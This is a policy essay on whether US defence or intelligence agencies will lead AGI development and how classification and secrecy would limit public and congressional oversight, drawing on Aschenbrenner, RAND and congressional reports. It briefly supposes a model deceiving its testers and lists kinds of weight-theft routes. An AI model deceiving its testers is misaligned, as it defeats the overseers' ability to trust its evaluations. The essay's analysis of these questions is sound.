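# Government defence programmes and the race to artificial general intelligence: who will lead, and what secrecy would do to public oversight

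## What a government AGI project is, and how secrecy works

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across all or nearly all cognitive work. Private companies build today's most capable general AI systems, known as frontier models, and the leading companies are American or Chinese. Some writers expect a government to take over the final stage of development before anyone reaches AGI, probably through its military or intelligence agencies. Much of what those agencies do is secret by law, so citizens and most legislators might learn of the main decisions only after officials had made them.

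Set out as an argument, the worry has four steps:

1. Governments will come to see AGI as decisive for national security.
2. Their defence programmes will therefore lead its development.
3. Such programmes are secret.
4. So the public cannot deliberate on AGI while the main choices are still open, and the governance of AGI suffers.

The argument has several steps. People who defend one step often have little to say about the next, and each step can be wrong even if the others are right.

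The belief that AGI will decide national security has official backing in Washington. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), told Congress that whichever country leads in key technologies will tip the balance of power, and recommended a national programme to build AGI. China may not share that goal. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, testified to a House committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and want to put AI to use instead. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for the same Commission, described a similar strategy of spreading AI through the economy, but left open whether China prefers this strategy or has merely adapted to a shortage of advanced chips. If the shortage explains the strategy, China could change course when its chip supply changes.

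A government can also think AGI decisive and still leave companies to build it. It can regulate those companies, buy from them, or ask for early access to their models. President Trump asked for early access in an executive order in June 2026. The order encourages developers to give the government 30 days of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

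Defence ministries do some of their work in public. In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), the U.S. Congress required the Pentagon to set up a committee on advanced AI, including AGI, and to report its findings by 31 January 2027. The report must be unclassified, though it may have a classified annex, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part.

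The last step combines two separate claims, that secrecy would shut out the public and that it would harm governance. Secrecy could shut out the public but do little harm to governance if cleared legislators, inspectors and judges did their work well in secret. AI companies also keep much of their work secret already, so a state project would damage public debate only to the extent that it hid more than they do or guarded it more strictly.

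The conclusion depends on all four steps, so doubts about each one compound. Someone who gives each step an 80 per cent chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain about 41 per cent (0.8⁴). That is still high for something so consequential. The chance that people will build AGI out of public view could be higher, since a civilian agency or a secretive company could also do it.

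### What counts as AGI

The Commission's definition of AGI is the one most likely to matter in American policy, but it sets two inconsistent standards. It covers systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", which would also outdo the best human minds at every task. A system that matched a competent accountant, translator and programmer at their own jobs would go a long way towards meeting the first standard but fall far short of the second. A government aiming to match human abilities might therefore declare success years before one aiming to surpass the best human minds.

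Other documents leave AGI undefined or use a narrower target. Section 1535 uses the phrase "artificial general intelligence" four times without defining it, although it does define "innovation ecosystem". *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, which reports a forecasting workshop, uses the narrower target of a system that makes the best teams working on AI algorithms ten times faster. In principle, one could test this by randomly assigning teams to work either for ten weeks without recent AI or for one week with the candidate system, then having judges compare the results without knowing which teams had used the system. This target is more precise, but a system might meet it and still be poor at much of what people do for a living.

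Translation can also mislead readers. The Chinese term that English writers often translate as "AGI" puts "general" before "artificial". Luong explains that in Chinese documents it means broadly capable AI and emphasises goals such as manufacturing productivity, without equating such systems with human intelligence. An American reader can therefore misread a Chinese plan for smarter factories as a plan to win the race to AGI.

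### The official American label "super intelligence"

Since autumn 2026, US federal documents have used "Super Intelligence", a term that is even easier to misread. Researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a system far beyond human ability, and Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, described Trump's use of the phrase as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing term of art. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September, requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in correspondence, reports, websites and policy documents. The Hindustan Times printed the full text in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. The order's legally binding clause gives "super intelligence" exactly the meaning that federal law already gave to "artificial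 intelligence", although the order opens by praising what frontier systems can do.

The label is therefore not evidence that the government has, or thinks it has, a system beyond human ability. MeriTalk, in *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, noted that the White House had applied it that same week to America.gov, a portal where people ask questions about government services. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What’s In A Name?* (2026), noted that the order changes no statute and that older regulations and contracts may keep the old wording, so both names will remain in use for years. The meaning could still change, because the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November 2026, to propose a new legal definition, which only Congress can enact. Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reported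 that some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate.

### Two tests and five forms

Governments are involved with AI in many ways, from security advice to procurement, but most of these do not amount to a government project. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* defines a government project as one in which the government decides whether and when to start and stop developing the model, and also acquires the finished model, so that it decides whether and how to use it.

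Neither test requires officials to do the engineering. Formal authority to start and stop the work is enough, even if a company chooses the data and runs the machines. The company may also keep a copy of the model, if the government can deploy its own copy as it sees fit.

Two hypothetical cases from the same study would not count as government-led projects. In the first, the White House receives a daily report on a company's training run, and the president can halt the run if safety or security fails. He never does, and the company finishes and deploys the model. The state has acted as a powerful regulator, but it never receives the model. In the second, the law requires any company that trains a model with militarily important abilities to give the state a copy. The state then has the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but had no say over the training. A project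 in which the state held both powers could count as government-led. The order of June 2026 falls far short of this, since it provides only early access, and only if the company agrees.

Under this strict definition, a government could hold great power over AGI without having an AGI project. For example, it might hold a veto over every large training run and subscribe to the resulting products.

The study divides government-led projects into five forms.

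| Form | What happens | Where the boundary lies |
|---|---|---|
| Consortium | The government coordinates two or more laboratories in one centralised project | Ownership is irrelevant; private, contracted and state laboratories can all take part |
| Private contractor | One company accepts a contract and does all the work itself | Political pressure to sign does not change the category, nor does a later order to put the contract first |
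| Government laboratory | One state laboratory does the work from start to finish | A private partner may run it, as at Lawrence Livermore, which the Department of Energy owns |
| Nationalisation | One company begins the work and one government laboratory completes it | The state may take the whole company, the project team or only the unfinished model's weights |
| Legal compulsion | One company does all the work because the government forces it to accept | The government must use a legal instrument, such as Title I of the Defense Production Act |

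Some of these would be much easier to hide than others. A large AI company's investors and thousands of customers would almost certainly notice if a government nationalised it, but a classified contract with the same company might not visibly change its public business.

Any of the five can be under civilian or military control. A project is defence-led if the Defense Department or an intelligence agency makes most of the decisions about starting it, stopping it and deploying what it builds. It is still defence-led if Congress authorised the work or the Department of Energy supplies the computers.

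Civilian control does not guarantee openness, though. The US Army ran the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In 1946 Congress moved atomic energy from the Army to a commission of five civilians but, as Arvin Quist recounts in *Security Classification of Information*, kept the project's rigid controls on information. A civilian AGI project could be just as closed, so the public might lose its say even if the prediction of a defence-led project turned out to be wrong.

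### Four kinds of secrecy

The secrecy around AI today is commercial confidentiality. Luong explains that American companies' advantage depends on their training know-how, the design of their computing infrastructure and the make-up of their data, so they guard all three as trade secrets and withhold their models' weights. A company owns its secrets and can publish them whenever it likes, and a court or legislature can demand the information without its members needing a security clearance.

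The state controls ordinary classification. President Obama set the present rules in the White House's *Classified National Security Information* (2009), or Executive Order 13526, whose preamble says that democratic principles require the government to inform the people of its activities. ISOO, the National Archives office that oversees classification, cited them as the current rules in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). An official has to decide that information is secret, and marks it Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to the damage that its release could do. Members of the public can request a review of particular information for declassification, and can appeal to a panel of experts and senior officials.

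A Top Secret clearance is not enough to gain access to a special access programme. According to ClearanceJobs, a trade site, access also requires a validated mission need, a formal "read-in" and sometimes more vetting. FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, describes three grades of programme. The government may admit that an acknowledged programme exists. The existence of an unacknowledged programme is secret, although the Pentagon must still report it to Congress. Waived programmes are exempt from the normal reports, and FAS says the Pentagon may tell only eight legislators about them, all senior members of the defence committees. The U.S. Air Force (2017) gives a slightly different list in its own policy, naming the chair, the senior minority member and the staff directors of the defence and intelligence committees, each within their committee's remit. On either account, if an AGI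 project were a waived programme, nearly all of Congress could vote on a defence budget without knowing that it funded the project.

The most unusual kind of secrecy comes from the "born secret" rule of the Atomic Energy Acts of 1946 and 1954, which makes information secret from the moment it exists, even if no official has classified or seen it. The rule comes from wartime practice. Quist writes that all information about atomic energy was "born classified" within the Manhattan Project, and that people gave little thought to principles until they wanted to release some of it. The law calls such information Restricted Data. According to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, it covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (the fissile material for bombs and reactors), and on the use of that material to produce energy,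 except what the government has since declassified.

The rule can reach people who have never held a government secret. In 1979 the government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The lawyer Goodale (1979) explained in *‘Born Classified’* that, under its theory, the government had to prove only that the information met the statutory definition and that the publisher had the knowledge the statute required. It did not have to prove that anyone had classified the information, leaked it or taken it from the government. The government dropped the case later that year, after similar material appeared elsewhere, and no appeals court ruled on the theory.

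The Acts cover only nuclear matters. They do not cover a new method of training AI, however powerful the resulting model, though they would presumably cover a nuclear bomb design that the model produced. Congress would have to pass a new law to make AGI research born secret. Such a law would bind university researchers and private firms as well as government staff, whereas a classified contract binds only the parties to it.

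### Five things to disclose or hide

Secrecy can also vary by subject. Outsiders might want to know whether a project exists, what its systems can do, what risks its staff have found, who makes the decisions and by what rules, and how the technology works. A government can disclose some of these facts and withhold others.

The government discloses that an acknowledged special access programme exists, and perhaps nothing more. The rules can be public even when the programmes are not. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024), which assigns responsibility for overseeing these programmes, is on an open website but does not reveal which programmes exist. By contrast, AI companies mostly offer products that anyone can try but use methods that few outsiders see. The report that Congress ordered under section 1535 could put the Pentagon's policy and guardrails in the public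 part and its assessment of adversaries in the annex. But the law does not specify how much must go in each part, so a short public report with a long annex would comply.

The five subjects overlap. When the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945, every other government learned that a fission weapon works and could pursue one with more confidence. News that an AGI project had succeeded might give rivals the same confidence, even without technical details. Findings about risk raise another problem, because a full account of how a safeguard failed can also show how to defeat it. A bare statement that a model had deceived its testers would reveal far less, and would probably give legislators most of what they needed to know.

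Technical know-how is the least necessary of the five for public deliberation. People argued about nuclear weapons for decades without knowing how to build one, but they could not have begun while the bomb project itself was secret.

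## The case that the national security state must take the lead

The most detailed argument that the state will run AGI development comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, an early member of the OpenAI team that studied how to control systems smarter than people. According to Dubach in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024. That June he published the essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *The Project*, he predicts that the US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He has a financial interest in the subject because he runs an investment firm focused on AGI, according to a biography he wrote for the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024).

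Aschenbrenner calls his main claim "not normative, but descriptive", though he also spends much of the chapter arguing that the state ought to lead. The two claims support each other, because if his reasons are good, they will probably persuade officials too. A reader can still accept his forecast that the state will lead and dread that outcome.

### How the state would come to take over

Aschenbrenner expected startling advances around 2025 and 2026, with AI outdoing people with doctorates at raw problem-solving and bringing big technology companies more than $100 billion a year. By 2027 or 2028, he expected AI agents to be automating software engineering and other office jobs. As these forecasts came true, he thought, leading scientists, executives and officials would come to agree that AGI was close. He compared this to the response to Leo Szilard, the physicist who foresaw the atomic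 bomb well before most of his colleagues. Szilard's warnings had little effect until experiments convinced the majority.

In Aschenbrenner's scenario, something then frightens the government into acting. An AI system might help a novice make a biological weapon, or hack critical systems on its own, or investigators might discover that Chinese spies have penetrated the leading American laboratories. He expects the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, and a government project to be under way between late 2026 and 2028. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. Superintelligence would follow by 2030.

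He expects the government to respond late and clumsily at first, then very quickly. After Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about the bomb in 1939, officials set up a committee, but Enrico Fermi got only $6,000 for his research. The committee ignored a British report of March 1941 for months, and the full effort began only that December. In early 2020 most American officials dismissed covid, yet within weeks Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of national income. The covid response is good evidence that a frightened Congress can spend quickly, but weaker evidence about who would run an AGI project, because private companies developed the vaccines.

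Aschenbrenner says that the project need not involve literal nationalisation, so Dubach overstates his position by describing it as a call for the largest peacetime nationalisation in American history. Aschenbrenner expects something closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture between the government, the cloud companies and the AI laboratories, which would agree more or less voluntarily to merge. Such a venture would be a consortium, but an ordinary contract might leave the company in control of training, in which case the project would not be government-led.

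Aschenbrenner's forecast is hard to score because it is so loose. He writes that the project will exist "in some form" and may be only nominally private. If any close relationship between the Pentagon and an AI company counted, the prediction could hardly fail.

### The Commission's "Manhattan Project" and events since

Aschenbrenner expected Washington to be asking around 2026 or 2027 whether it needed a Manhattan Project for AGI, but the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, was already recommending one in November 2024. The first of the ten key recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 commissioners voted for the report, but they voted on all 32 of its recommendations together, so the vote does not show how strongly each of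 them supported this one.

The Commission asked for two powers. Congress would authorise and fund broad multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The secretary of defense would also give items that AI development needs a "DX rating", the highest priority for defence orders. Suppliers must fill DX orders before any others, so a chip maker might have to keep its commercial customers waiting. Both powers are procurement tools, which fits Aschenbrenner's comparison with Boeing. The recommendation does not cover safety, oversight, secrecy or who would decide when to stop a training run. The programme might therefore "acquire" AGI without being government-led in the strict sense.

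The Commission's evidence on China is weaker than its call for a race suggests. In its key findings, the Commission judged the United States to be ahead in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models, and described China as having "mixed success" in AI. It cited an estimate that Chinese firms were about five years behind the leaders in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips. It also reported that China was pursuing many efforts to build advanced models, some led by the government and others "ostensibly private", and developing AI for autonomous military vehicles and battlefield decisions. But none of the key findings describes a Chinese programme to build AGI.

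China could still pose a military threat despite a large American lead. The Commission noted that military and intelligence uses probably need only a fraction of the computing power that the commercial market needs, so a country could trail commercially and still field formidable military AI. But the Commission also blamed some of China's difficulties on the inefficiencies of state-directed innovation, which sits awkwardly with its recommendation that the American state direct a race. More recent work for the Commission suggests that the race may instead be about industrial data. Luong argues that China is using openly released models to gather such data from its factories, and that this could give it an advantage even if American controls on training hardware succeed. A secret American AGI project would do little to counter that advantage.

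Congress does not appear to have funded the programme. In June 2026, the law firm Steptoe's selective list of AI bills, *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), showed one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent. The list omits the defence act that contains section 1535, so the lack of a funding law on it is only weak evidence. Section 1535, which only orders a study, is probably the closest Congress has come to the Commission's proposal.

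The executive branch has moved further, with its voluntary early-access order of June 2026, but by early October it had not publicly started anything like the Project. President Trump named a head for a new "Super Intelligence Force" that month, but it is too early to judge what the force will do. A small classified project could exist without outsiders knowing, but Aschenbrenner's version has almost certainly not begun, because merging the leading laboratories and spending trillions of dollars would be very hard to hide. He could still be right, since his window has only just opened and runs to the end of 2028.

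### Why he thinks companies are not up to it

Aschenbrenner gives four main reasons why the state should lead: the risk of foreign theft, the need for a lawful chain of command, the hard decisions about safety, and the need for a stable international outcome.

The safety argument concerns the period when AI systems would take over AI research and improve very quickly. Commercial competition could push every company to hurry through it. A careful country might use some of its lead to slow down, for example by delaying a training run for three months after tests of a model's trustworthiness gave unclear results. Aschenbrenner imagines leaders weighing such a delay as intelligence reports arrive that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. A company might never see those reports, and it could not make its rivals wait. He thinks regulation would be too slow for a situation that changes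 every week. He is "not confident" that a government project would handle this period well, but he thinks it would do better than competing start-ups.

This is a good argument for giving someone authority over all the companies at once. It is a weaker argument for a government project, because a regulator with the power to halt training could order the same delay. To justify a government project, Aschenbrenner has to show that a regulator could not act fast enough even with access to the intelligence and the power to issue immediate orders. He mostly has in mind a slower kind of regulation, in which officials spend years on evaluations and standards.

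He argues that only governments can organise international alliances and stop dangerous technology from spreading. He proposes a close partnership of democracies, modelled on the Quebec Agreement, under which Roosevelt and Churchill pooled their work on the atomic bomb. Other countries, including some non-democracies, would receive a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects and accepted limits on dangerous uses. He takes this idea from the bargain behind the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Governments would have to negotiate both arrangements, but they often negotiate over products that private companies make. The Quebec Agreement was also secret, so an alliance that copied it would share information among more governments while still keeping it from their citizens.

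### Stolen weights and the route to secrecy

The security argument is the strongest of the four and leads most directly to secrecy. Training a frontier model costs far more than running it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, cited a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and estimated that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). Someone who steals the weights pays only to run the model, and can remove any restrictions the developer put on its use. If the model is militarily decisive, a theft could erase overnight a lead that took a country years to build.

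RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff of frontier AI companies, and identified 38 ways to steal a model's weights. They defined five security levels, each designed to stop a more capable class of attacker than the last.

| Level | What it should usually withstand | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by better hackers | Multifactor login, regular software updates and basic staff training |
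| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Access only through software that makes copying hard; two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers, who can mount more than 100 a year | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; vetting of investors; four independent layers |
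| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Storage on a completely isolated network; supervision of everyone who enters; eight independent layers |

Some developers may have had trouble meeting the lower security levels. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops, which SL2 forbids.

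Companies can reach the lower levels with good practice and commercial products, but RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. The list of attacks includes bribery, extortion, planting a spy among job applicants, armed break-ins and military takeover. A company can hire guards and better engineers, but it cannot run a counter-intelligence service or defend a data centre against soldiers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since begun to turn SL5 into detailed requirements, and an essay for the think tank IFP proposes a national effort to reach it.

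SL5 also means working under the conditions of classified programmes. RAND's benchmark calls for protection equivalent to that for Top Secret/Sensitive Compartmented Information, a category that covers much of what spy agencies know. Aschenbrenner says staff would face extreme vetting and constant monitoring, have less freedom to leave, and work inside a SCIF, a secure facility for handling such information.

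Know-how is harder to contain than model weights, which are files that an organisation can lock in one place. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extended the five levels to the techniques that make AI systems better, and identified 44 ways they could leak. Some techniques can pass to a rival in a brief conversation or through a glance at a screen. A project that took this threat seriously would have to control whom its researchers talked to and what they published. Those controls would affect public debate, because the people who best understand a system's dangers are usually the ones who know how it works.

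However, this argument does not establish the need for a secret state project. RAND wrote of assistance from the national security community, and soldiers could guard a company's data centre while the company still decided when to train its models. States also lose secrets, and RAND lists several US intelligence agencies among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. There are also reasons to doubt that a single large project would be harder to steal from than several smaller ones. The experts disagreed sharply about the top security levels. Some thought that SL3 was enough against every attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. If the second group is right, the country would bear the drawbacks of secrecy without preventing the theft of the model weights.

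Even SL5 requires a government to hide only the weights and some details of the defences around them. The 2026 framework adds technical methods. Neither gives a reason to conceal that a project exists, who can order a training run or, in most cases, what risks the staff have found. A classified programme might keep all of this secret anyway, but it would need another justification.

### Who would check the chain of command

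Aschenbrenner's remaining argument is that no chief executive or company board should command superintelligence, which he expects to be the most powerful military weapon in existence, at least at first. A company head who controlled it might even be able to overthrow the government, whereas the state has courts, an elected legislature and generals who refuse illegal orders. In a line that Dubach quotes, Aschenbrenner says that American checks and balances have held for more than 200 years. He also says that AI laboratories' special governance arrangements collapsed the first time anyone tested them.

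The comparison is hard to dispute if the alternative is a private citizen with an army. But the checks Aschenbrenner relies on work only when the people who operate them know what is going on. A committee cannot cut off money for a programme it has never heard of, and a court cannot rule on a decision that nobody knows enough to challenge. Aschenbrenner acknowledges part of this problem in a footnote, where he writes that Congress and even the vice-president did not know about the Manhattan Project, and that the country should probably not repeat this. He suggests that the Senate confirm the AGI project's key officials. That would give senators a say in who runs the project, but they would still need some way to learn what those officials did after being confirmed.

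Defenders of a state project can reply that the United States already holds nuclear weapons on these terms. Warhead designs and war plans are secret, yet few people conclude that private companies should have their own arsenals. The public knows that the weapons exist and that the president commands them, Congress approves the funding, and cleared legislators can examine much of what is kept secret. This is a serious reply because it shows that a democracy can keep the technical details of a terrible weapon secret without giving up control of it.

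The nuclear comparison is less reassuring about the years before a weapon exists, since Americans could not debate the bomb until after Hiroshima. Aschenbrenner himself expects many of the hardest decisions about superintelligence to come during development, perhaps within a single year. The role of private companies would also differ. They make components for nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one, whereas he describes his AGI project as "unprecedentedly privatized" by comparison.

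Aschenbrenner's argument also contains a tension. He says that a chief executive could seize power without the cooperation of the company's employees, because AI would have replaced most of them. The same would be true of a government project. A president who wanted to misuse nuclear weapons would need officers to carry out the order, and they might refuse. If AI systems did most of the work of the project and of the armed forces, far fewer people would be able to refuse, and the check that Aschenbrenner admires in generals would weaken just when the country most needed it. Legislators and judges would then have to do more to prevent abuses of power, but in a classified project they would know only what officials chose, or were forced by law, to disclose.

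## The case that companies will stay in front, tested against precedents and forecasts

People who expect companies to stay in front think AI will follow the pattern of other technologies that armed forces depend on but private firms developed and still supply. Every tank and missile factory needs electricity, yet no government launched a Manhattan Project for electricity or moved electrical engineers to a secret site. Governments also buy steel and explosives from private firms, and are often not the largest customer.

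In their view, a state keeps its military edge by adding a few secret steps to the end of an open production chain. The B-2 stealth bomber needs jet engines and electric power, but a rival with both still could not build one without the right engineers and blueprints. The government can guard those and leave the rest of the industry alone. Nuclear weapons are unusual because governments oversee so much of their supply chain, so the Manhattan Project is a poor guide to most military technology. Computing is a weaker example than steel because the American military paid for much of the early work on computers and networks. But once a large civilian market existed, companies took the lead and the armed forces became their customers.

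AI fits this pattern if a model is a raw input, like electricity. A general model does not contain an army's war plans or details of what its sensors can see. A defence agency has to add that information, which it already knows how to keep secret, but it can buy the model, as the Pentagon does under its current agreements with AI companies.

The pattern no longer holds if the model itself is the weapon. If a thief could copy a model's weights and have the equivalent of thousands of expert hackers at work the next day, the government would have no secret last step to guard. The pattern was easier to defend in 2024, when models needed a lot of extra software to do useful work. Aschenbrenner himself pointed out that GPT-4 alone solved only about 2 per cent of the problems in one software engineering test, compared with 14 to 23 per cent with such software. As developers build those abilities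 into their models, a government protects less by guarding only its own additions.

### Control without ownership

A government could also gain control of AI companies without taking them over. Cheng and Katzke (2024), in *Soft Nationalization*, agree with Aschenbrenner that national security fears will push the US government to tighten its control of frontier AI, but they expect it to do so gradually and to keep full nationalisation as a last resort. They list thirteen sets of policy tools, many of which range from ordinary regulation to something close to direct control. The government could station officials permanently inside AI laboratories, as it stations inspectors at nuclear plants. It could require its approval for large training runs, vet a company's customers, or put its own people on the board, as it might with a failing bank.

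They give practical reasons for expecting this. Several of the companies were each worth more than $1 trillion in 2024, and their AI teams are closely tied to the rest of the business. Seizing only the AI teams would upend the companies' long-term plans and provoke a fight with shareholders in court and Congress. Many American policymakers also believe that competition between private firms gave the country its lead, so they would fear losing that lead if they ended the competition.

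Other writers reach similar conclusions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts a partnership between the US government and companies, because the government has for decades had little interest in large state-run projects or experience of them. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) compares AI with nuclear technology and space launch, and predicts that the state will claim control over strategic uses without owning the underlying technology.

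Cheng and Katzke are closer to Aschenbrenner than they suggest. They read him as predicting total nationalisation, but he does not think the project has to go that far. Their own list of tools includes merging important AI teams into a federal agency, which most people would call nationalisation. Their forecast covers so many outcomes that it is nearly as hard to refute as his.

*Soft Nationalization* makes its most useful point in a reply to a reader, which distinguishes owning frontier AI from controlling it. The government could therefore lead a project through a combination of "soft" tools, such as requiring companies to get permission for each training run and to hand over the finished model, even though the company kept its name, staff and shareholders. These tools might also attract less attention than a takeover, because the government could classify the permissions and the terms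 on which it received the model.

### Talent, speed and politics

Participants in a 2025 workshop run by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and reported in *The US Government’s Role In Advanced AI Development*, repeatedly raised practical obstacles to a state project. Four of the 11 said that government laboratories were far behind companies in computing power and especially in talent. One thought that nationalisation might backfire if employees resigned in protest. Another pointed out that military control might exclude foreign nationals, which would hurt laboratories that employ many of them.

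In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, Martin and Halina explain why the bomb project could recruit more easily. Many of Europe's best physicists had fled to the United States in the 1930s, and the war then allowed the government to gather nearly everyone with the most relevant skills. AI researchers work for rival businesses, and a government at peace has no comparable way to bring them together. This is a strong objection to building AGI in a government laboratory, but a weaker one to using a contract or a consortium, because researchers could then keep their jobs and salaries.

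Rapid progress is a more awkward problem for Aschenbrenner because his case for a state project depends on it. It gives officials more reason to step in but less time to do so. Four participants thought the system they were forecasting might arrive within several years, before a slow-moving government had a plan. Aschenbrenner expects a shock to make officials act quickly, but if it comes after a company has finished the decisive system, the government may acquire that system without having led its development.

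Procurement would slow things further. Congress would have to fund most kinds of project, and officials might not want to pick one winner from several strong companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* points out that the main legal tool, the Defense Production Act, gives government orders priority but is not designed for directing a company's work. A consortium might avoid some of these problems. One workshop participant noted that it might need only coordination and no public money.

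The argument from American politics has weakened since 2024. Cheng and Katzke thought that policymakers' faith in free markets made nationalisation unlikely. But an article from the Council on Foreign Relations argues that the Trump administration's interventions in the economy form a single pattern, one that both free-market conservatives and some Democrats have condemned. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, the Pentagon's clash with the AI company Anthropic in early 2026 over military use of AI brought the question of nationalisation into public view. Free-market principles are therefore a poor reason to expect this government to leave AI companies alone, though it may still prefer pressuring them to running one.

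### Companies already outspend the Manhattan Project

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, once said that a government that became serious about superhuman AI would be "likely to out-resource any private company", according to Analytics India Magazine's *Is There An AGI Race Between Nations & Private Tech Companies?* So far, companies have spent far more than governments.

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan $720 billion to $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), which added up their forecasts at the end of October. EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) gives the same range. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), a study for the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that the Manhattan Project cost 0.4 per cent of American GDP in its peak year, and the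 Apollo moon programme 0.8 per cent. The same shares of GDP in 2025 were about $122 billion and $244 billion. The four companies' planned spending for 2026 is therefore about six times the Manhattan figure and three times the Apollo figure.

These comparisons overstate the companies' lead. Some of their capital spending is not for AI, and much of the AI spending pays for data centres that serve customers instead of training new models. The four companies are also rivals, whereas the Manhattan Project spent its money on one goal. Even so, Amazon alone plans to spend $220 billion, close to the Apollo figure.

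The Pentagon is not trying to match this spending. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons, told Luisa Rodriguez in an October 2025 interview that AI accounted for roughly 1 per cent of the US defence budget. On a $1 trillion budget, that would be $10 billion, which the four companies spend in about five days. Scharre rejects the idea of a spending race and thinks armed forces are competing over who can adopt AI best.

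But the companies may not be able to keep this up. In the third quarter of 2025, Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion of cash left after investment, according to a Financial Times tally relayed in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. A year later they were $45.2 billion short, and Google's parent and Meta planned to sell securities to raise more. If investors lost patience before anyone reached AGI, a company might accept more government control in return for government money.

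### What a state could still add

Berg and Ho also estimated that a national project could carry out a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations by the end of 2027. That is around 10,000 times the amount used for GPT-4 and 500 times the amount used for the largest model known when they wrote in July 2025.

Berg and Ho made the calculation in two ways. In one, the government spends $244 billion a year for three years, four-fifths of it on chips, and the computing power each dollar buys rises by 30 per cent a year. Running all the chips for 100 days at 40 per cent of their full speed gives 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. In the other, the government pools most of the AI chips in the country, including those that Nvidia would sell by the end of 2027. Together they would equal 27 million H100s, a chip widely used for AI at the time, and yield about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. This run would need 7.4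 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. But the country already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired power in 2027, so Berg and Ho did not expect electricity to be the main obstacle.

They estimated that such a project would bring a run of this size forward by about two years, assuming it had the money and political support. They were not predicting that the project would happen. A war over Taiwan might prompt it but also cut off its supply of chips. Engineers also have to carry out a series of smaller tests before a very large run, and extra money does little to speed these up because they have to happen in sequence.

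Since then, the four companies' planned spending has risen to about three times what Berg and Ho assumed a government would spend each year, so more public money would add less than it seemed to in 2025. But Berg and Ho estimate that pooling the companies' chips would by itself give the largest project four to five times as much computing power and bring progress forward by about a year. The companies are rivals and unlikely to do this voluntarily, but a government might be able to make them. The best case for a state project therefore now depends more on the government's authority over the companies than on its budget.

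### When money can buy the result

Extra resources bring AGI closer only if researchers know how to use them. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, ask how anyone could tell when researchers had reached that point, and compare the problem with building an atomic bomb. In 1932 the United States could have spent 40 per cent of its GDP on nuclear physics and probably still not had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew how to divide the work. By 1942 scientists had divided it into separate engineering problems, such as enriching uranium and shaping explosives, that thousands of people could work on at once.

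Levin and Maas call this stage the "runway", when the main theoretical breakthroughs are done and a huge injection of money could bring success within several years. In 2020 they saw three possibilities for AGI. The field might need more basic research before it reached the runway. It might already be there, if scaling up existing methods was enough. Or there might never be a runway, because the last step would be one cheap, unpredictable discovery, in which case a vast state project would have no particular advantage.

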